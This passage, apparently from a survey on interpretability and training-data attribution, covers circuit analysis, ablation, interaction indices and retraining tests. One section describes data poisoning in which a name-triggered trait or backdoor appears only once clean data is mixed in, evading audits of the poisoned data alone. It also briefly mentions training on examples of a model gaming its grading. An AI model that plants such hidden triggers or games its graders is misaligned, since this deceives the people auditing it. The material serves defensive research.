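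Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't produce a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where changing an internal step had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network they trained had exactly one.

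These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, although a language model learns many more tasks and its circuits might therefore be better determined. They used mask optimization to find an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each produced the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero. Over 20 searches, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

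The complement tests make this result harder to interpret. With the first circuit removed, GPT-2's accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone. Either way, the model doesn't simply contain two independent copies of the skill.

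Chen and colleagues' accuracy measure is also lenient, since a circuit only has to rank one name above the other. They trimmed the shared connections to a circuit of just three, which was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 of layer 10, and from there to the output. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, that head works against the right answer by suppressing whichever names it attends to. The circuit probably succeeds because the head, with its other inputs set to zero, attends evenly to every word and so suppresses John, which appears twice, twice as much as Mary. The intact model does depend on these connections, since removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, although removing any one left it above 99%. But it may not use them in the same way, because a circuit that does the task in isolation can be a shortcut that the ablation created.

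### Later components compensate

Ablation can also understate how much a component does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the answer's logit, with every other component held at its original value. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers are free to respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation might also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

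When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer near the middle of the network, later components made up for about 70% of its lost contribution. If the layer had added 2.0 to the answer's logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2, where backup heads took over when they ablated the name movers. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect for individual heads in several models and across ordinary training text, and described it as imperfect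 and noisy.

"Self-repair" suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the compensation is there beforehand, as a fixed opposition that ablation releases. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied these neurons' signal by degrees. If a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its false twin, setting it to v gives a dose

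λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 swaps in the twin's value. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a downstream component r followed a straight line, own_r + γ_r λ. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the main neurons even in the unmodified model. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range. This evidence covers one kind of question and a single output token. If the pattern holds more widely, an investigator could measure the opposition in advance and allow for it.

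The formula also shows why setting an activation to zero isn't neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The uninformative value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 takes it past its value on the false statement and gives a dose of −2, which pushes the verdict toward "false".

### The result depends on the test

Besides zero ablation, researchers can replace an activation with its average over many prompts or with its value on a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit under several reasonable combinations of ablation choices. The original 87% score came from replacing whole heads with averages at particular token positions. When they ablated individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, and other combinations gave scores below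 0%.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether you average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 3/3, or 100%, even though the circuit matched the model on neither sentence. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (200% + 80%)/2, or 140%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

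Different ablations can correctly identify different circuits. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model with a known algorithm, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping in the corrupted value changes nothing and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit has to include the connection. Which circuit is right depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

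A circuit's score also depends on the prompts used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits on variants of the IOI sentence other than those used to find them. A circuit found using sentences with filler scored 0.33 on plain two-person sentences, 0.18 on sentences with filler, and −0.18 on sentences with three people.

### Contradicting one circuit

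These problems change what counts as a conflict with a data account. Suppose the internal investigator reports Chen and colleagues' first circuit as "the IOI circuit". The data investigator finds the training examples that most strengthened that circuit's connections, retrains the model without them, and sees the circuit weaken while the model still picks the right name. This refutes only the claim that the model needs this particular circuit. The retrained model may be relying on another circuit that would have passed the same tests.

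The same argument could excuse any failed prediction, because an investigator can always propose another circuit afterward. To prevent this, the internal investigator should look for alternative circuits before seeing the data account's results, and state what each one predicts. If every circuit that passes predicts that the behavior will survive the retraining, but the behavior disappears, the two accounts really do conflict.

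### How far agreement narrows the choice

Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that a mechanism is more credible if different methods find it and it predicts behavior on new prompts. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the prompt repeats a string of random words and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. They used five sets of words, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed, and ran ACDC three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

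The circuits performed similarly even when many of their connections differed. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only about 38% of their combined connections. Yet across the five models, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy, on average, on a fresh sample of prompts from the same band. Circuits from rare and common words also mostly worked on each other's prompts, although in the largest model those from common words reached only 72% on rare ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In the largest, these shared connections included all 25 heads that showed the attention pattern of induction heads, the known copying mechanism covered in a later section.

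Agreement can therefore show which heads matter and what they do, even when the exact connections vary. Makou and colleagues also trained small models to switch between two rules depending on a cue. The same tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these models, so they can detect real differences.

Testing predictions on new prompts is more useful for rejecting bad circuits than for choosing among good ones, because the differing Pythia circuits predicted about equally well. The level of agreement between methods is hard to interpret when one method is much weaker. For example, a gradient-based method shared only 28% to 60% of its connections with ACDC, but its circuits also got at most 24% of the answers right at the same circuit size.

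A more demanding φ makes the circuits more similar. When Chen and colleagues used another mask-optimization method and scored circuits only on the IOI answer, the least similar pair had an overlap of 6%. When they required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair had an overlap of 34%, so most of the connections still differed.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic position that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts and controls behavior. That may be enough for suppressing a behavior, but it is less satisfactory for comparing the explanation with one based on training data, because training could have built the alternative circuits from different examples.

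### Before relying on a circuit

The investigator should choose the prompts, φ, the ablation value and the token positions before the search, and report them with the circuit. Changing one choice at a time shows which parts of the result depend on that choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting prompts by swapping in similar words, partly because other methods may push the model into states it never normally reaches.

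The test should match the claim. If the circuit is claimed to be a set of connections, the investigator should ablate individual connections. Keeping every output of each chosen component is a more lenient test, because it also lets information through connections outside the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the core common to all five conditions scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy under the lenient test. A random circuit of the same size gives a baseline, and the spread of scores across prompts shows whether the circuit fails on some prompts despite a good average.

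To guard against self-repair, the investigator can measure direct as well as total effects, and ablate suspected backups together.

The most informative check is to look for a different circuit that passes the same tests. Repeating the original search on new samples of prompts shows which parts of the circuit are stable, and adding a penalty for reusing its connections shows whether a very different circuit would also pass. If one does, the first circuit is not the only candidate explanation for the behavior, and the investigator should compare the data attribution account only with predictions that both circuits share.

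## Measuring interactions among examples and among components

Two tables show how much a group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' separate effects. In both, A and B are groups of training examples, and φ is the misalignment rate of a model trained with the listed groups present.

The first pair is redundant, meaning that either group produces nearly the full effect alone.

| Groups present | φ | Drop in φ compared with both |
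|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.32 | – |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.32 |

Removing A lowers φ by 0.02, and so does removing B. The sum predicts a drop of 0.04 for removing both, but the actual drop is 0.32, eight times as large. The interaction is the joint effect minus the separate effects:

φ(both) − φ(A only) − φ(B only) + φ(neither) = 0.32 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0 = −0.28.

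The second pair is complementary, meaning that neither group has any effect without the other.

| Groups present | φ | Drop in φ compared with both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 | – |
| A only | 0 | 0.30 |
| B only | 0 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.30 |

Each removal now lowers misalignment by 0.30, so the two effects sum to 0.60, twice as much misalignment as the model ever showed. The interaction is +0.30. Two investigators could each remove a different group, see the behavior disappear, and report that they had found its whole cause. Both experiments would be sound, and removing either group would be enough to fix the behavior.

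The same calculation works for components of a trained model, with ablation in place of retraining. A main component and its backup match the pattern in the redundant table, so self-repair can make an important component look unimportant when it is ablated alone.

A and B can be different kinds of things, such as a set of suspect examples and a direction in the model's activations. Suppose the misalignment rate is 30% in the original model, 2% with the direction ablated, 3% after retraining without the examples, and 1% with both changes. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.01 = +0.26, which is consistent with the examples teaching the behavior through the direction. If each change alone had lowered the rate to 15% and both together to zero, the interaction would be zero, and the examples and the direction would look like separate contributors. This test assumes that the direction still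 represents the same trait in the retrained model, which the investigator would have to check.

### Interaction indices

With more than two items, the interaction between two of them depends on what else is present. Let v(S) be the value of φ when only the items in S are present. The interaction between i and j, given S, is

Δ_ij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

An interaction index combines these numbers into a single score for the pair. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. For n items, it is

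I_ij = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] Δ_ij(S),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i and j, and |S| is the number of items in S. The weights look complicated, but they just give each size of S the same total weight and divide it equally among the sets of that size.

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set of items the same weight. With many items, most sets contain about half of them, so the index mainly describes a model that is missing about half. The Shapley–Taylor index makes the scores add up to the total effect. Its pairwise version scores each item by its effect alone and divides the rest of the total among the pairs.

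The Fourier version describes v as a sum of simple patterns, one for each combination of items T. The coefficient for T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S),

where |S∩T| is the number of items in both S and T. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give formulas for converting these coefficients into the other indices. For a pair, the Banzhaf interaction is four times the Fourier coefficient. In the redundant table, for example, the coefficient is −0.07 and the interaction is −0.28.

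The indices can give quite different numbers for the same data. Suppose a model shows a misalignment rate of 0.30 only if four particular examples are all present. By symmetry, each index gives all six pairs of these examples the same score.

| Index | Score for each pair |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.100 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.075 |
| Shapley–Taylor, pairwise version | 0.050 |
| Fourier coefficient | 0.019 |

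Only the Shapley–Taylor scores add up to 0.30. Deleting two of the examples from the full dataset would also show an interaction of 0.30, but none of the four indices gives that value, because they also average over datasets that lack the other two examples. An investigator who plans to delete a few examples from a large dataset should probably care most about Δ_ij(S) when S is nearly the whole dataset.

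Computing any of these indices exactly is infeasible for real training data. The 5,900 examples of bad career advice contain 17.4 million pairs, and each pair has 2⁵⁸⁹⁸ possible sets S. Researchers therefore either approximate the interactions with calculus or search for the few that are large.

### When adding influence scores works

Adding influence scores sometimes works. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make it fail. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on five datasets for tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, mostly from examples that resembled one another, and retrained without each group. The summed scores ranked the groups by effect well, with rank correlations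 between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effects.

The predictions also ranked naturally occurring groups well. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's contributions ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this success. They built artificial datasets on which the summed score and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs. They also analyzed the removal of k identical copies of one example, and found that

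effect ≈ summed influence / (1 − k·h),

where h is roughly the share of the loss's curvature, along the direction in which that example moves the model, that comes from a single copy. Suppose there are ten copies and h is 0.09. Removing one copy has about 1.1 times the predicted effect, while removing all ten has 10 times the predicted effect. The shortfall is worst when the group supplies most of the evidence on some point and little else in the data can replace it. Those are often the groups that an investigator most wants to find.

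*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) corrects the estimated shift in a model's parameters when a group of training examples is removed. If the group is a fraction p of the data, the method divides the usual estimate by 1 − p, because the remaining examples count for more once the group is gone. It also adds a term for how the group's curvature differs from that of the full dataset. These corrections improved the estimates for logistic regression. On handwritten digits, with half the training data removed, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose by more than 55%.

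On a small neural network with two hidden layers, Basu and colleagues found that both the summed and the corrected scores underestimated the effects of groups, and that neither correlated significantly with the effects measured by retraining. The high correlations for logistic regression are therefore weak evidence that summed scores will rank groups well in a language model.

### A pairwise term for influence functions

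*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* keeps the usual estimate of how the parameters shift and improves the estimate of how φ responds. Let δ be the shift from removing a group S. The standard influence function uses only the slope of φ. Including its curvature as well gives

Δφ ≈ ∇φᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_φ δ,

where H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. The earlier derivation supplies the shift:

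δ ≈ (1/N) Σ_i u_i, with u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i, θ*),

where the sum runs over the examples in S. Substituting it gives

Δφ ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ∇φᵀu_i + (1/2N²) Σ_i Σ_j u_iᵀH_φ u_j.

The first sum is the ordinary additive score. The double sum counts each pair of different examples twice, so the interaction between examples i and j is (1/N²) u_iᵀH_φ u_j. If φ curves upward in every direction, the interaction is positive when removing i and removing j would change the model in similar ways, and negative when the changes oppose each other.

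In this work φ is a loss, which good examples lower, so redundant examples have a positive interaction. If the loss is 1.00 with neither of two examples, 0.70 with either one alone and 0.68 with both, the interaction is +0.28. In the table for the redundant case at the start of this section, φ was a rate that the examples raised, so the interaction was −0.28.

A version of the earlier one-number model shows what the new term adds. Suppose the training data are 100 numbers with a mean of 4, including 20 copies of 9, so training sets θ to 4. Let φ = (θ − 9)²/2 be the loss on a test number of 9, which is 12.5 when θ = 4. Removing the 20 nines raises φ.

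| Method | Estimated rise in φ |
|---|---|
| Summed influence | 5.00 |
| Summed influence plus the pairwise term | 5.50 |
| Actual retraining | 7.03 |

The pairwise term accounts for only a quarter of the gap. The rest comes from the error in the estimated shift in θ, which the influence function puts at −1.00 instead of −1.25. The correction by Basu and colleagues fixes this error, and the two corrections together give the right answer in this toy model.

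In neural networks, though, combining the two either made little difference or made the estimates much worse. This is probably because the trained parameters may not change smoothly as a group loses weight, which makes the second-order estimate of the parameter shift unstable. The curvature of a test loss is safer to use because the loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

The main test covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a small image network, ResNet-9, on photographs. For each combination, the researchers built 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 to a group, and retrained the model without each group in turn. The rank correlation between summed influence and the actual effects ranged from strong to almost none. The version with the pairwise term had the highest correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 above the sum.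 The researchers chose these groups to be hard for additive scores, so the advantage would probably be smaller for groups of unrelated examples.

For logistic regression, the interaction between two examples equals the product of the model's errors on them, multiplied by a measure of the similarity of their inputs. Similar examples therefore count as redundant if they have the same label, since the model learns the same thing from each, and as complementary if their labels differ, since together they show where one class ends and the other begins.

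The researchers also used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. They added examples one at a time, favoring those with good individual scores but penalizing overlap with examples already chosen. The table gives the results on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and AQuA, and the average over all seven tasks.

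| How the researchers chose the data | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

Choosing the individually most influential examples did worse than choosing at random. Adding the pairwise term reversed this, and the method came first on five of the seven tasks, ahead of three other selection methods too. It did not come first on GSM8K, where two methods that pick examples resembling the test questions scored about 58. The extra computation took only 0.07 GPU-hours per task, out of a total of about 31.

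This is good evidence that ignoring overlap harms data selection. It is less direct evidence about attribution, because the researchers compared their estimates with leave-group-out retraining only on the small models. The estimates for Llama could rank candidates usefully and still be far from the true interactions.

### Searching for large interactions with SPEX and ProxySPEX

Another approach is to switch many items off at once, record what happens, and work out which combinations explain the results. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this with the words, sentences or image patches in a model's input. The same mathematics applies to training examples and attention heads, because in each case the investigator chooses which items are present and measures φ.

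SPEX looks for the largest of the 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients for n items. It relies on two patterns that researchers have seen in many models: only a few coefficients are large, and most of those involve only a few items.

SPEX first chooses the masks, which are lists of the items to keep. It sets up eight random switches, each of which flips about half the items, and runs the model on all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of switch settings. A Fourier transform of the results gives 256 totals, each the sum of a different share of the 2ⁿ coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one large coefficient.

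To find out which combination of items that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain items flipped in every mask. The coefficient changes sign if the combination contains an odd number of the flipped items and stays the same otherwise, so the pattern of sign changes over several repeats identifies the combination. SPEX chooses the flips according to an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, so it can still identify the combination when a few signs are wrong.

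SPEX does this with three different sets of switches. Once it has identified a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals in the other two. Some of those totals then contain only one large coefficient, which SPEX can identify. SPEX repeats this process until it finds no more coefficients.

For 100 items, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five items, although there are 75 million possible combinations of exactly five. 20,000 runs of a large model still take a lot of compute, and 20,000 training runs are usually impossible.

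ProxySPEX cuts the number of runs by about a factor of ten. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that large interactions tend to build on smaller ones. When they took the largest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and dropped one item from each, more than 80% of the resulting combinations were also among the largest. The method has four steps:

1. Choose random masks, run the model on each, and record φ.
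2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to predict φ from the mask. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and they are good at learning interactions that build on smaller ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which takes no further runs of the model, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate those coefficients directly from the recorded results.

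The method works less well when a large interaction isn't accompanied by smaller ones among the same items. It still works for complementary pairs like the one above, because their single-item Fourier coefficients are also large. A behavior that appears when exactly one of two items is present is harder for it to handle, because the single-item coefficients are all zero.

**Training images.** Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They used published results from 300,000 models that an earlier project had trained, each on a random half of the photographs. For each of 60 test images, φ was the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one.

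In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that redundant images tended to look alike. Complementary images, which they call synergistic, often came from different classes and seemed to mark out a boundary together. In one example, the model's output for a test photograph of a car depended jointly on images of a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe.

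These examples are plausible but hard to evaluate, because the researchers present them as pictures and don't retrain the model without those images. They also call their rule for picking synergistic groups a heuristic, and note that one group it picked contained redundant photographs of birds.

**Attention heads.** The same team studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history. They chose three groups of layers, near the start, middle and end of the model, each with 96 attention heads. In each group, they switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, each time measuring accuracy on 120 questions. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so each group took roughly two and a half hours on a single GPU, whereas the CIFAR-10 study had needed 300,000 trained models.

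They then used the results to decide which heads to remove, and tested the smaller models on the remaining 111 questions. The models pruned using ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned using additive scores and the best of 5,000 models pruned at random. The heads' effects were mostly additive in the early layers. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, and most of them were between heads in the same layer.

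That last result seems to conflict with research on self-repair, in which later layers compensate for earlier ones. But each group covered only three neighboring layers, so the experiment could not detect compensation over longer distances. The random masks also switched off about half the heads in a group, whereas self-repair experiments usually remove one component from an otherwise intact model, and components may interact differently in the two cases. The experiment also used zero ablation, which isn't neutral, and tested only one school subject.

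### When clean data makes other data matter

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found something close to the complementary table in real models. When they fine-tuned models on "poisoned" examples, prepared to teach an unwanted trait, the trait hardly appeared. When they added clean examples of the same kind of task, it appeared strongly. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

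Earlier research showed that training a model to answer with archaic bird names can make it write like someone from the 19th century on unrelated subjects. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 answers that used archaic names for American birds, all addressed to a user called Michael. When they then asked it general questions that mentioned Michael, another language model judged that only 8.1% of its replies sounded like the 19th century. They trained the model again with 20,000 more answers, which gave other users bird names that are still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for questions that mentioned Michael and stayed low for other names.

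Clean data alone produces almost no such replies, so the interaction between the two datasets is around +60 percentage points. The grader was lenient, so the exact rates are uncertain, but leniency could hardly explain such a large difference between Michael and the other names.

The second experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The team tested whether the patch would also make the network mistake 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. It did for 9.8% of the test images at first, and for 60.5% after the team added correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%. Every run used the same amount of training, so neither extra data nor extra training explains the rise.

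Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data cannot show which one accounts for the trait, and the penalty determines how the regression weights them. The task is a much more prominent feature of the text than one name, so it can explain the trait with a smaller coefficient, and the regression attributes nearly all of the trait to it. The trait therefore rarely appears when the trigger is in a question on another subject.

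Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the trigger. In the regression, the fraction of the trait that the model assigns to the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists assigning the trait to the task and to the trigger, in units of training examples. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

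| Clean examples added | Share assigned to the task | Share assigned to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 3% |
| 100,000 of the same task (q = 1) | 1% | 76% |
| 100,000 unrelated (q = 0) | 96% | 3% |

With no clean data, the penalty's resistance to the trigger is 30 times its resistance to the task, so the task gets 30 times the trigger's share. The 100,000 clean examples raise the resistance to the task from 50 to 100,050, far above the 1,500 for the trigger. Unrelated examples have no effect because they contain no evidence about the task.

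Measurements inside the model fit this explanation. In another experiment, a copy of the model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers, which served as the poisoned data. The team found a direction in the activations for answering in German and measured how far fine-tuning moved the model along it. Training on the poisoned lists alone moved it only 100 units for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for other prompts, and the model never answered in German. Training on a mixture of poisoned and clean lists moved it 600 units for Michael prompts, and the model answered 74% of them in German. For other prompts, the activations changed by about as much as before, but mostly in directions unrelated to German.

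The German direction produces the behavior, and removing either dataset prevents it, so the mechanistic and data-attribution accounts are compatible. They would conflict only if someone had ranked the poisoned examples by training on them alone, found almost no effect, and concluded that they were harmless.

The regression has clear limits as an explanation. It predicts that the trait can never be learned from poisoned data alone, but another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from enough poisoned lists. It also leaves out the choice of optimizer, which mattered in the experiments. The team found no homeopathic learning with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made Qwen3-8B broadly misaligned without any clean data. All the language models they tested were small.

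The effect of a dataset depends on what the developer trains on alongside it. An auditor who fine-tuned a model on only the 600 poisoned bird names and tested it would find little wrong. Inspecting the clean examples would reveal nothing either, because they really are clean. The audit therefore has to test a model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that include features that distinguish one data source from the others, such as a name, a template or a system prompt.

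The same problem can affect safety training. Some developers take training examples that contain bad behavior and add a system prompt that openly asks for that behavior, so that the model will link the behavior to the prompt and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues did this with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's replies to general questions were misaligned, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When clean examples were mixed into the training data, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but stayed near the untrained model's level under an ordinary one.

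### What pairwise indices still miss

A pairwise index can overlook redundancy among three or more items. Suppose φ is 0.30 as long as at least one of three examples is present. Removing any one or two of them from the full dataset changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction measured there is exactly zero. Removing all three lowers φ to zero. The Shapley interaction index detects the redundancy, giving each pair a score of −0.15, but only because it includes cases in which the third example is already gone. The career-advice data, in which a random 5% of the examples had the full effect, appear to have the same redundancy on a much larger scale, and deleting two examples at a time would show no effect.

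The influence-function version also shares a weakness with single scores. Gradients nearly vanish for a fact the model has learned well, so the pairwise terms for the documents that taught that fact are close to zero too.

Two large groups of examples can also interact without any single pair of examples showing a detectable effect. In the bird-name experiment, 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples form 12 million pairs. If an interaction of 60 percentage points were spread evenly over those pairs, the effect in each would be far too small to detect. An investigator who suspects that two sources of data work together should treat each source as a single item and train four models: with both, with each alone, and with neither.

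Whether two datasets interact can depend on the scale of φ. Suppose a model is misaligned 1% of the time with neither dataset, 10% with either one, and 55% with both. As a difference in rates, the interaction is 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = +0.36, which looks like strong synergy. But each dataset multiplies the odds of a misaligned reply by 11, whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero on a log-odds scale. Both scales are valid, but the rate matters more for judging harm, while the log-odds may be more informative about whether the datasets affect the model through separate mechanisms. Two investigators who use different scales could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an interaction exists.

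Interactions are also harder to measure precisely than single effects, because each one combines four results. If each misalignment rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points. The interactions of −0.28 and +0.30 in the opening tables would be easy to distinguish from noise, but an interaction of 0.05 would not.

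## Retraining the model to test both accounts

Influence scores, circuits and interaction indices can all be used to predict what would happen if the data or the model were different. Retraining tests the predictions about data. It can also test an account of the model's internal mechanism if the investigator examines the retrained model's internals as well as its behavior.

### Changing the data

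An investigator can delete, mask, replace or duplicate a group of training examples suspected of contributing to the behavior. Each option also changes something else about the training run.

Deleting examples shrinks the dataset, so later examples arrive at earlier steps and in different batches. Masking leaves the examples in place but discards their gradients, so the model doesn't learn from them and the rest of the data keeps its original order. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used masking to study how attention heads form in the Pythia models.

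Replacement keeps the dataset the same size, but the result depends on the new examples. If sound medical answers replace harmful ones, misalignment may fall because the harmful answers are gone or because the sound answers counteract the harmful ones that remain. Clean data can also strengthen a trait, as happened in the bird-name experiments.

Duplicating the suspect examples tests whether more copies strengthen the behavior or make it appear sooner. This can reveal an effect that deletion would miss, for example when the model would have learned the same thing from other examples slightly later.

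The investigator also has to choose where training starts. Starting from scratch tests the examples' full effect, while starting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute but tests only their effect after that point. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used both starting points and changed the data only while the heads were forming.

### Controls

When a model trains on its data only once, removing a fifth of the data also removes a fifth of the training steps. To separate the two effects, Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining career-advice examples until the number of steps matched the original run. This hardly changed the results of filtering.

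This control made a large difference in another of their experiments. Training on only the top-ranked 1% of the examples produced little misalignment. But that 1% was 59 examples, or four steps at their batch size of 16, so training ended before the ten-step learning rate warmup did. When they repeated the same examples for the full number of steps, most of the misalignment came back. Repetition has side effects, such as memorization, so the results are worth reporting with and without it.

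A second control is to remove random groups of the same size as the suspect group. The investigator should draw several and match them to the suspect group in total length. A stricter version also matches a property that could explain the result more simply. For example, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests whether repeated phrases alone might account for its findings by using a comparison set with the same repeated phrases as the top-ranked examples.

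The investigator should also compare the effects of removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the data in order of rank. If many examples teach the model the same thing, the behavior may stay constant over most of this range and then drop sharply, so testing only one percentage could suggest that the examples have no effect. Paulo and colleagues also split the ranking into tenths and trained on each tenth separately, which tests the middle of the ranking as well as the extremes.

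### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of how well attribution scores predict retraining results is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation used earlier to compare methods. Because φ varies with the random seed, the actual result for a subset S of the training data is F(S), the average of φ over models trained on S with different seeds. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, so five seeds for each would take 500 training runs.

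Too few seeds make every method look worse. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that

measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance in φ between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. They estimated λ for three common tests. The last two columns apply their formula to a method that predicts F(S) perfectly.

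| Model and task | λ | Highest possible score, one run per subset | Highest possible score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations, which differed from rank correlations by at most about 0.02 in the reported tests. MAGIC's near-perfect scores do not contradict the formula, because MAGIC predicts a training run with a fixed seed.

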